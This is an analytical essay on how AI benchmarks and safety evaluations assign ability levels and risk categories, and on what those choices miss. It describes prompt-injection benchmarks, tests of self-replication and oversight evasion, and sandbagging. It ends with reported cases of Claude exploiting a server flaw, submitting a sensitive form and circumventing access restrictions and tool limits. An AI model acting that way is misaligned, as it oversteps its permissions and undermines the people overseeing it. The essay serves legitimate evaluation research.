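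But the original computer science questions were labelled automatically from a list of verbs, while the new ones were labelled by a panel of GPT models. A difference between the two methods would look like drift even if the questions had stayed at the same level. On a smaller set of social-science questions, Wang and colleagues found that the automatic labels matched those of human experts only 47 per cent of the time. If the automatic labels were equally unreliable in computer science, a model that always kept to the right level would have appeared to do so about 47 per cent of the time, which is well within the observed range.

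The comparison between prompts is more trustworthy, because the same panel labelled both sets of results. With one prompt, the models had to work out the level of the original question themselves, and 32 to 40 per cent of the new questions matched it. When the prompt named the level, 36 to 58 per cent matched, and five of the six models improved. So naming the level seems to help, but the study can't establish how often models write a question at the level requested.

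### Several kinds of thinking in one question

In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) label the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In one example, Michael has 58 golf balls, loses 23 on Tuesday and 2 on Wednesday, and the model has to work out how many are left. Its reasoning on this primary-school problem covers five of the six levels. The model restates the numbers (remember), identifies what it has to find (understand), splits the problem into two days (analyse), subtracts (apply) and checks the result (evaluate).

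Labellers therefore need a rule for mixed cases. When one step involves several kinds of thinking, Zoumpoulidi and colleagues label it by the highest. Applied to the whole problem, that rule would give the label "evaluate", because the model checks its subtraction, whereas a rule based on the main activity would give "apply". Two people and a language model following the same written instructions agreed almost perfectly on 1,633 steps, with kappas of about 0.9. They might have agreed just as well on different labels if the instructions had used the other rule.

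The mix also depends on the model. On the same mathematics problems, 28 per cent of Phi-4-reasoning's steps counted as remembering, against 9 per cent for a small Qwen3 model. Some of that difference is superficial, since Phi-4-reasoning often ended by repeating its final answer many times, but the question alone clearly does not determine the kind of thinking used to answer it.

Bose and Thomas (2026), in *LearnOpt*, found the same difficulty with questions from NEET, India's entrance exam for medical schools. Two small language models gave the same label to 68 per cent of 74 questions (kappa = 0.51). They mostly agreed on questions that ask for the false statement in a list, which are recognisable from their format. They disagreed mainly about whether a question requires applying a principle, combining two topics or using a formula, and many science questions require more than one of these.

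### Hard questions and high levels

Labellers can easily mistake a hard question for a high-level one, an error that creates a gap between levels. In the closed-book medical exam studied in *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, students averaged 73 per cent on "remember" questions, 70 on "understand" and 74 on "apply". The exam had only four "apply" questions, but across the other 124, students scored only about three points higher on "remember" than on "understand", and scores varied far more than that within each group.

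People are also poor judges of difficulty. In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, two groups of judges rated the questions of a dental exam, and their agreement on difficulty (kappa) ranged from 0.03 to 0.47. Designers should therefore measure an item's difficulty from test-takers' answers and keep it separate from the item's level.

Specialised knowledge causes a similar problem. In the Korean exams, GPT-5.4 rated 40 per cent of the A1 questions but 77 per cent of the A3 questions as requiring professional knowledge, so a model could fail at A3 because it lacked the facts. Kim and colleagues responded by building 287 new questions that keep the knowledge of an existing question but make it harder to apply. They also tested models with the relevant facts supplied, so that ignorance of those facts could no longer explain a wrong answer. But they discarded any question that a weaker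 model still answered correctly after one rewrite, so the new questions may be hard for reasons unrelated to application.

### Analysis for a person, recall for a model

Thomas, who co-wrote *LearnOpt* with Bose, was preparing for NEET at the time and labelled ten of its questions without seeing the paper's definitions. He called all ten "recall", including five that the language model had labelled as elimination questions. Bose and Thomas explain that, to someone who has practised the format for months, checking five statements feels like remembering five facts. Ten questions labelled by one student are very little evidence, but they illustrate that a question's level can depend on the test-taker as well as the question.

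Language models have been trained on far more questions than any student has practised. A child may have to reason to work out how many handshakes three friends exchange, but a model's training data probably contains the puzzle many times. A level assigned according to how people answer a question is therefore a hypothesis about how a model answers it. Evaluators can test this hypothesis by changing the question's details so that a remembered answer is wrong. If accuracy falls sharply on the new versions, the model was probably recalling answers to the old ones.

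### EduEval's two-step rule

In *EduEval*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a two-step rule for mixed questions. Their benchmark has 11,150 questions for Chinese schools, divided into 24 tasks and six levels: memory, understanding, application, reasoning, creativity and ethics. To place a task, they identify its dominant mental operation and then use Webb's Depth of Knowledge, an educational scale, to decide how much depth it requires. They record any secondary operations, but these do not change the label.

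The rule would sensibly classify the golf ball question as application, because the work is mostly subtraction. Asking about depth separately is also a good idea, but Ma and colleagues then merge the two answers into one list. Memory and understanding go with the two shallower depths, application and reasoning with the third, and creativity with the fourth. The list has no separate place for a question that demands unusually deep understanding, so asking about depth adds little.

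People can also disagree about which operation is dominant. One of EduEval's application tasks is to sort remarks from real lessons into nine categories, such as "guidance" and "doubt", but in the revised version of Bloom's levels, classifying is a form of understanding. Another application task is to grade essays, which looks more like evaluation.

These choices affect the results. Ma and colleagues conclude that models are much stronger at memory than at application. Spark-X1, the best model overall, averaged 90 per cent on the memory tasks and 75 per cent on the four application tasks scored by accuracy. But it scored only 28 per cent on one of those four, the classroom remarks, and averaged 91 per cent on the other three. For GPT-4o, leaving out the same task cuts the gap between memory and application from about 21 points to 11.

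Ma and colleagues required their annotators to agree on more than 90 per cent of subjective labels, but they give no kappa for the levels. They also used a classifier with 91 per cent accuracy to check the levels of about 12,000 questions. At that accuracy, it should flag about 1,000 labels even if all of them are right, but it flagged only 91. It may have flagged only the clearest cases, or it may have learned to recognise the tasks, in which case its output would match whatever level the designers had chosen for each task.

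A sample reasoning question in *EduEval* asks for the smallest multiple of 9 that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 6. No such number exists, because multiples of 9 leave a remainder of 0 or 3. This may be a translation error, but anyone who tried to solve the question before labelling it would have noticed.

EduEval's rule is therefore useful for making labellers consistent, and less useful for finding out what a model's score at each level measures.

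### What to publish about the labels

A benchmark's designers should publish their rubric, including borderline examples and the rule for mixed questions, along with the label each rater gave before any discussion. They should also name any language model that did the labelling, because a change of labeller can look like a change in the questions. Bose and Thomas found that their two models used the labels in different proportions, so they relabelled 136 questions to keep this difference from being mistaken for a change in the exam.

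Reports of rater agreement need to give the raw percentage, kappa and the number of questions checked for each set of labels. *PolicyLLM* (2026) sets a reasonable standard. Its raters labeled 600 questions independently and reached a kappa above 0.80 for Bloom's levels, and their disagreements went to a senior expert. It also helps to give the same raters some questions twice, as *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did, because raters who label the same question inconsistently are unlikely to agree with each other.

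For each level, readers also need the number of questions and their subjects, formats and measured difficulty. Designers can recalculate every model's scores using only the first rater's labels and then only the second's. If a model's weakness in analysis appears with one set of labels but not the other, they should report only the total score.

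## How one level is assigned to a whole system

Even if every question has the right label and every ability has a trustworthy score, an evaluator who wants to call a whole system "Competent" or "Expert" still has to combine those scores, because AI systems are much better at some things than at others. The rule used to combine them can determine which level the system gets.

This example compares two invented systems. The first has percentile scores of 99, 99, 95, 92, 90, 85, 70, 55, 40 and 10 on ten abilities, and the second scores 74 on all ten. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, Competent starts at the 50th percentile, Expert at the 90th and Exceptional at the 99th. Scores below the 50th percentile count here as Emerging.

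| Merging rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | Emerging (10) | Competent |
| Level reached on at least 90% of abilities | Emerging (40) | Competent |
| Mean score | Competent (73.5) | Competent |
| Level reached on more than half | Competent (85) | Competent |
| Level reached on at least half | Expert (90) | Competent |
| Highest score | Exceptional (99) | Competent |

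The uneven system can get any of four levels from the same scores, depending on the rule. It ranks below the even system under the first two rules and above it under the last two. Changing "more than half" to "at least half" moves it from Competent to Expert.

The level also depends on the list of abilities. If the designers split the weakest ability into two, and the system scores 10 on both, it reaches the Expert cut-off on only five of 11 abilities. Under the "at least half" rule it drops to Competent, though it can do what it could before.

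Even the mean is ambiguous. The system's average percentile is 73.5, but few people are that good at ten things at once, so its average score would rank above the 73.5th percentile of people's average scores. If scores follow bell curves and each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5 among people, the system would rank at about the 89th percentile. With a correlation of 0.3, it would rank at about the 93rd, which is Expert.

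### "Most tasks"

Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of tasks counts as "most". The uneven system is Competent if the word means more than half, but Emerging if it means 90 per cent. They mention the 90 per cent figure only as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to set.

Morris and colleagues also give a much stricter test for ruling a level out. To show that a system is not an AGI at some level, a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. The uneven system's score of 10 might be enough to rule a level out. They expect a real AGI's remaining failures to be too unusual to matter in practice, but that doesn't help classify a system that passes most of the tests and fails at something ordinary. They leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory.

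The table by Morris and colleagues lists the chatbots of 2023 twice, as Emerging AGI overall and as Competent narrow AI for a few tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports only the narrow placement and wrongly adds that the framework denied current systems any level of genuine AGI. Morris and colleagues had tried to prevent such confusion by recommending that developers describe a model's mix of levels in its documentation.

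*The Geometry of Benchmarks* avoids the vagueness of "most" by requiring a minimum score in every family of abilities. A system's score in each family is its lowest on any set of tests in that family. This rule is clear, but adding tests can lower a system's level and never raise it. A single unlucky result can also lower the level. For example, a system with an independent 95 per cent chance of passing each of 20 sets of tests has only a 36 per cent chance of passing them all.

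### Ten domains at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, divides intelligence into ten domains drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. It scores each domain out of ten and adds the scores to give a total out of 100.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
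| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two years. A lowest-score rule would have shown no progress, because both models scored zero for retaining new information over the long term. The total is more useful for following the general pace of AI, but the zero is more useful to an office that wants an assistant to remember this week's instructions next week. A total of 90 could belong to a system that scores 9 out of 10 in every domain, or to one with full marks in nine domains and no lasting memory.

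Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to give priority to breadth, but the abilities inside them still get very unequal weights. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as keeping a musical beat, and theory of mind is worth two. Even when every category has the same weight, the designer's choice of categories affects how much each ability counts. Burnell and colleagues include planning in executive functions and treat social cognition as a separate faculty, so giving each of their ten faculties ten points would make social skills count for far more.

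Burnell and colleagues cite this definition among recent attempts to measure progress towards AGI, and object that existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare systems robustly with people. The second objection seems fair, because the definition's "well-educated adult" describes a standard, and a system earns points for tasks, not for how it ranks against a sample of adults who took the same tests.

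Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anybody can assess a system by hand and use the best tests available at the time. That makes it harder to raise a system's score by training it on the answers, but two assessors may score the same system differently. The published scores are also coarse. Both models got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts), and a model that hallucinated half as often might still get none.

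A theory of human abilities may also divide machines' abilities in the wrong places. Ilić and Gignac had tried to fit categories from the same theory to language models' scores and failed. Morris and colleagues warn that psychological tests may lack construct validity for computers, and want researchers to check first that the tests are suitable.

### A single statistical scale

The research group Epoch AI derives the weights from data. Its Epoch Capabilities Index applies the item response theory formula, σ(aθ − b), to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so a and b describe a benchmark and θ is a model's overall capability. Epoch estimates all three from many models' results and reports a rescaled θ as the index.

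A simple average fails here because developers rarely test their models on the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models. The formula can place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as the tests overlap enough across the full set of models.

An index like this assumes that one number is enough. Since a is positive, a model with a higher θ has a higher expected score on every benchmark. If one model is better at coding and another at reading charts, at least one of those results must deviate from the formula's prediction. Kearns's dominant factor suggests that a single number summarises performance on language and reasoning tasks fairly well, though that result depended on the scale. The index also doesn't measure any ability that its benchmarks leave out.

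*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* recounts a deeper objection from François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles. Chollet argues that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason. If he is right, better statistics will not help, because the scores are flawed before anyone combines them.

Epoch's index has no built-in levels. Its zero point and units are conventions, and a high score doesn't mean that a model outperforms a given share of people. Anyone who wanted to call a model "Expert" based on its score would have to add a comparison with people and choose a cut-off.

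### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rates AI on each ability separately. Its AI Capability Indicators, published as a trial version in June 2025, have nine scales of five levels each. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the AI of November 2024 at level 3 on four scales: language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It rates AI at level 2 on the other five, which include problem solving, social interaction and the handling of objects.

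The merging problem also occurs within each scale. To reach a level, AI must reliably show "most aspects" of the ability described there. The level 3 description for language includes advanced logical reasoning, yet the experts put language models at that level while noting that the models could not reason analytically in a well-formed way. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* uses stricter wording, under which AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that point. A policymaker who read only that chapter would expect too much of a level 3 system.

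Each rating also describes the best AI of any type, so the nine ratings together do not describe any one system. OECD's *From PISA to AI* rates creativity at level 3 because of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. It rates problem solving at level 2 because of older rule-based software, while language models reach only level 1. An average of the nine ratings would therefore not describe any existing system.

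The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could mark human-level general intelligence, so the lowest score would determine whether AI meets the standard. But if the ratings continue to describe the best AI of any type, nine specialised systems could together meet the standard by each reaching level 5 on a different scale, without any of them being general.

A level also means different things on different scales. The OECD acknowledges that it expects hallucination and related weaknesses to disappear at different levels on different scales, and that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Adding a 3 for language to a 2 for metacognition therefore gives a total with no clear meaning.

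The OECD planned to update the ratings in early 2026. As of June, the project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, but no new edition of the indicators. The published ratings therefore leave out the reasoning models of 2025 and everything since, and are a poor guide to AI in late 2026.

The OECD's new measure does merge the scales. It compares the nine ratings with what each occupation requires and calculates an "AI Capability Gap". Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative work has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. The OECD stresses that some occupations are more exposed to language systems and others to robots, a difference that the total alone does not show.

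### Google DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues report a profile of their ten faculties in place of a level, and their protocol for producing one has three stages.

Evaluators first test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, so that a low score indicates a particular weakness. They should stay private, because a system that has seen the questions may only be repeating the answers. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, since AI systems fail at some of those, and others should test the limits of human ability. The tasks should also vary in format, to avoid confusing format with level, as happened in the urban planning study.

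Next, a large representative sample of adults with a secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, evaluators calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results side by side, with margins of error.

The protocol still merges scores, because each faculty's score combines results from many tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest either aggregating the task results or using item response theory. Their interpretation of profiles also makes the lowest score decisive again, because they argue that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

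Most people would fail a version of that standard. If scores follow bell curves and each pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 scores above the median on all ten. A system that did so would be above the median more consistently than nearly everyone in the comparison group.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a task may not isolate the faculty it is meant to test and that test questions may leak into the training data. Scores distorted by these problems would look the same in a profile as accurate ones. They also concede that nobody has yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects real work, so companies still need to test a system on the job they want it to do.

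Another caveat is that a score can depend on more than the model. Developers surround a model with instructions, search tools, calculators and sometimes other models. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing this whole system, because it is what people will use and because outsiders often can't separate its parts. They admit that the result is awkward, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. In the invented example, tools that raised the two weakest abilities to 60 would lift the uneven system from Emerging to Competent under the lowest-score rule, with no change to the model. A published profile therefore needs to list the tools, and people in the comparison group need access to the same ones.

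The protocol is still mostly a plan. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### The case for one level

A profile often doesn't show which of two systems is better, because one is clearly ahead only if it is at least as good on every ability. If ten abilities were unrelated, that would be true of only one pair of systems in 512. Real abilities are related, and newer models often improve on most of them together, but each of two leading models may well be better at something. A single level or index settles the comparison and is easy for a newspaper to report.

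Laws and contracts also require a yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones points out that a declaration of AGI can trigger regulation, change contractual rights and move company valuations. The paper also examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on "many" cognitive tasks. Current systems could qualify only under definitions based on task performance. They did not qualify under definitions based on capability levels, psychological tests or efficient learning, and the economic definitions could not settle the question without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The word "many" is itself a very lenient merging rule, but merging rules are only part of the disagreement, because the definitions also measure different things.

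A law can apply to a system because of its score on one ability, whatever its overall level. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might become strong in chemical engineering before it becomes strong in ethical reasoning, which could be dangerous. Under a lowest-score rule, such a system could remain Emerging, and a law that applied only from Expert upwards wouldn't cover it. A law with a cut-off for chemical engineering could. If an employer is filling a job that requires six abilities, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another, the lowest of those six scores matters most, and the scores for the four abilities the job doesn't require don't matter.

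An average or an index is better suited to tracking the general pace of progress, where nobody is relying on a particular ability. Even then, a report can include more than the label "Competent". For the uneven system, it could include that the system is Competent by its mean score, at least Expert on five of ten abilities, Competent on three and below Competent on two, and name those two.

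## How the choice of categories shapes what safety evaluations measure

A safety evaluation gives no information about dangers outside its categories, and one of those may be the danger that matters. Suppose a company sorts the dangers of its new model into cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. It sets up a team for each category, and each team spends its budget on tests for its own category. The published report shows low risk in all three. Nobody was assigned to check whether the model switches off the software that monitors it, so the report doesn't cover that risk. A reader may well conclude from the three results that the model is safe.

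A missing test result should not change a reader's estimate of how a model would behave. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model would switch off its monitoring. If a test that catches this behaviour nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.80), or about 2 per cent. Without the test, it stays at 20 per cent, even if the model did well on weapons tests.

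Lists of categories can encourage people to collect data before they have a question, a habit that Frické blamed on the pyramid. Once a list has a heading for "bias" or "reasoning", evaluators can keep adding test items under it without asking what decision the results will inform. The comparison is imperfect because most benchmark designers do start with a question, such as how much a model knows. Problems tend to arise later, when somebody uses the results to answer a different question.

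### Fixed tests for familiar risks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 test only for risks that researchers had already described, using prompts fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of a known type of risk, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts until one gets past a model's safeguards. Five examine problems that specialists know well but safety testers usually ignore, such as the drop in performance when a model is given unfamiliar data. Only two look for dangers that nobody had predicted.

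The last number is less serious than it looks, because nobody can write a fixed test for a danger they haven't thought of. A more worrying result is that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they leave out. The others could do so in a paragraph, which would stop readers from treating a good score as a general assurance of safety.

Rows in a report can also look equally important when they are not. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The table below applies their formula to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model.

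| Type of request | Refused | Share of real requests | Harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The refusal rates are all fairly high, but the values in the last column vary by a factor of about 800. Yu and colleagues print different results for the last two rows, about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content. Those numbers don't follow from their formula, which puts the two categories in the opposite order.

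Frequency isn't a sufficient guide either. Requests for help with a biological weapon are presumably very rare, so they would rank near the bottom of such a table, even though a single useful answer could be catastrophic. Yu and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to measure severity as well. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines.

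### The European list and six benchmarks

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause severe harm across the Union. A Code of Practice explains how they can comply, and lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities for them to consider. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how well existing benchmarks cover that list. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which items on the list each question tests. Some of the totals were:

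| Item on the European list | Type | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | Propensity | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | Propensity | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | Capability | 642 |
| Offensive cyber operations | Capability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Capability | 17 |
| Autonomy | Capability | 5 |
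| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Capability | 0 |
| Automated AI research | Capability | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues also gave the six benchmarks equal weight, so that the largest would not dominate the results. On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2 per cent concerned reliability. The shares for all the items add up to more than 100 per cent because one question can count towards several items.

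Part of the gap follows from the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues listed 23 that leading developers use, chose five of them, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. All six consist of questions with answers, and it is hard to see how such questions could test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The researchers left out SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark on their list that OpenAI and Anthropic both use. Including it might have made the total of 17 questions on weapons much higher.

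The zeros therefore mean only that these six benchmarks contain no such questions. Other tests exist. RepliBench, also from 2025, sets AI systems 86 tasks related to self-replication, such as obtaining a model's files and finding computers to run them on. Prandi and colleagues have good grounds to conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show compliance. But their suggestion that developers are "flying blind" goes too far, because developers also run their own tests.

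The large counts need as careful a reading as the small ones. The knowledge test MMLU supplies 115,700 of the questions, but the exam itself has only about 16,000, so most of the total must be the practice questions that come with it. Gemini classified 88,648 MMLU questions as tests of hallucination, on the grounds that a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. But a student who picks the wrong option in a chemistry exam has not invented anything, and Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this classification confuses ignorance with making things up. It also illustrates Frické's complaint, since the questions were collected first and assigned to a safety category later.

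Grouping the items into broad risks makes coverage depend even more on how people draw the categories. Prandi and colleagues used four such risks and reported that 88.2 per cent of the questions are relevant to harmful manipulation, but nearly 94 per cent of those are about hallucination and bias. If only questions about manipulating, persuading or deceiving counted, coverage would drop to 0.3 per cent. Of the 844 questions relevant to loss of control, 813 come from the category "misalignment with human intent". Most of these are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, which a model could memorise without following.

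The labels for rare items are also uncertain. Before using Gemini, Prandi and colleagues compared its labels with those of experts on 597 questions and found good agreement, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. But if only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern weapons, that sample would probably contain none of them. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, the sample would contain only about five. So although the agreement is good evidence that the common labels are accurate, it tells us almost nothing about the rare ones, which matter most here.

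### Forty benchmarks for AI agents

Question-and-answer tests miss a growing share of what AI systems do, because companies now use them as agents that send emails, run code and buy things. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, collected 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 that test whether agents behave safely. They sorted them by where the danger comes from:

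| Source of the danger | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Malicious content that the agent comes across, such as a web page with hidden instructions | 13 |
| Other agents | 9 |
| The task itself, such as a sales target that is easier to meet by breaking a rule | 8 |
| The agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
| A user who asks for something harmful | 4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers test outside attacks more than risks arising in the agent. Seventeen benchmarks involve a malicious user or malicious content, while six test the agent's own tendencies. But the size of the imbalance depends on how we classify another eight benchmarks, which cover cases such as an agent breaking a rule to meet a sales target. No attacker is involved in that case, and Li and colleagues use it as an example of agents misbehaving without being attacked. If those eight benchmarks count as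 tests of the agent, the comparison is 17 to 14.

A category with many tests can also have large gaps. Seven benchmarks focus on agents' memory, and the six that cover only memory all test what happens when an attacker plants false information or hidden triggers. None of the six tests a more ordinary failure, in which an agent's software replaces the early part of an overlong conversation with a summary that leaves out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions. A table that reported only "memory: 7 benchmarks" would hide this gap, though a table would reveal the one in robustness, the tenth of their risk categories, because no benchmark focuses on it.

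Twenty-four of the 40 benchmarks measure only safety, not whether the agent is useful. An agent that refused every request could get a perfect score on many of them.

#### Twelve models, four tests

Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm has users ask for harmful things. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in the material that an agent reads, a type of attack known as prompt injection. ODCV-Bench puts agents under pressure to meet a target by breaking rules. These are the results for five of the models, on a scale where 0 is the safest score and 1 the least safe:

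| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Incomplete | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement across all four tests with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). With four unrelated rankings, W would average 0.25, so they found no evidence of agreement.

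Some disagreement between safety rankings is to be expected. A house can have strong locks and no smoke alarm, so a fire inspector and a burglary inspector can rank the same houses differently without either being wrong. Whether a model refuses a criminal's request may be just as separate from whether it cheats to meet a target. If so, the mistake is using either ranking as a ranking of safety in general.

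AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test resistance to prompt injection, so their results should agree. Yet GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini fell for nearly every attack in AgentDojo and none in InjecAgent. InjecAgent's attacks have been public since 2024, so developers may have trained their models to resist them. Ten of the 12 models fell for none of these attacks, so InjecAgent barely distinguishes between them.

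The AgentDojo results could also be wrong. Li and colleagues argue that the results are genuine because models performed about equally well in most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But a scoring error would affect every workplace in the same way. Li and colleagues calculated the attackers' success rate by subtracting AgentDojo's "security" score from 1. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction would have reversed the results.

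Reversing the AgentDojo results would greatly change the conclusion. Recalculated from the published scores with the usual correction for ties, W is about 0.19. With the AgentDojo results reversed, it is about 0.56, which would seldom happen by chance (p ≈ 0.01), and GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini would be among the safest models on three of the four tests. This doesn't prove there is a mistake, but somebody should check the AgentDojo column before citing the study as evidence that safety tests disagree.

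### What company policies include and leave out

The categories in AI companies' safety policies matter more than those in most benchmarks because they determine which dangers a company promises to look for. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The assessment covered only what the policies promise, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests.

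Nine of the 12 companies monitor between two and four types of risk, usually cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four areas the assessors looked for, so it would have ranked above OpenAI on a simple count of areas, but OpenAI scored higher for coverage, 63 per cent against 43. OpenAI divides the risks from autonomous AI more finely, with separate entries for replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do).

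Few of the policies explain what they leave out. On this criterion, only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10 per cent. (The assessors disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its policy.) OpenAI and Meta publish the conditions a risk must meet to be included, such as being plausible, severe and measurable, but they do not explain which conditions the excluded risks fail to meet.

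Requiring that a risk be measurable makes sense if the aim is to set a precise threshold. But it keeps risks that nobody can yet measure off the list, and people then have little reason to develop ways of measuring them. Cohere's reason for excluding autonomy and self-replication has the same weakness. The company objects that the methods for studying how likely these dangers are have "limited" maturity. That may be true, but weak research on a danger should leave us unsure about it rather than convinced that it is small.

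A company could make up for a short list by committing to look for new types of risk, but none of the 12 scored above 10 per cent for this. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". Stelling and colleagues found no policy that described a search for categories nobody had listed.

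Some of this has changed. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the May 2025 policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, had already acknowledged that the older policy had so far come into force mainly to deal with serious misuse by people. Their report dealt instead with harmful actions that a model might take by itself, and rated the risk that these would contribute to a later catastrophe as very low but not negligible. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview began from a similar danger, a model that uses its access within an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions.

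### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Weapons and cyberattacks are mostly questions of capability, since a malicious user supplies the intention. When a system acts by itself, its propensities matter as well. The European Code adds affordances, the opportunities that a system gets from where and how people use it. A simple formula puts the three together:

expected incidents = tasks × chance of an opportunity × chance that the system tries × chance that it succeeds

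Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks, and 1 per cent of them offer an opportunity to do harm. The agent tries in one out of every 1,000 of those cases and succeeds half the time, which makes five incidents. If it succeeded every time it tried, there would be ten. If it still succeeded half the time but tried in one case out of ten, there would be 500. A capability test measures only the success rate, not how often opportunities arise or how often the agent tries.

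One can check this against real behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of action by its model Claude:

- It exploited a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
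- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers that the cases it has found had minimal impact.

None of these actions appears to have needed rare skill. Any agent that can use a browser can submit a form, and a developer would normally count that as a useful ability. A capability test would have shown that Claude could submit a form, but not that it would do so at the wrong moment. Some tests might even have rewarded the behaviour. If a task is to find a figure behind a paywall, a grader who checks only the figure will give full marks to an agent that got around the paywall.

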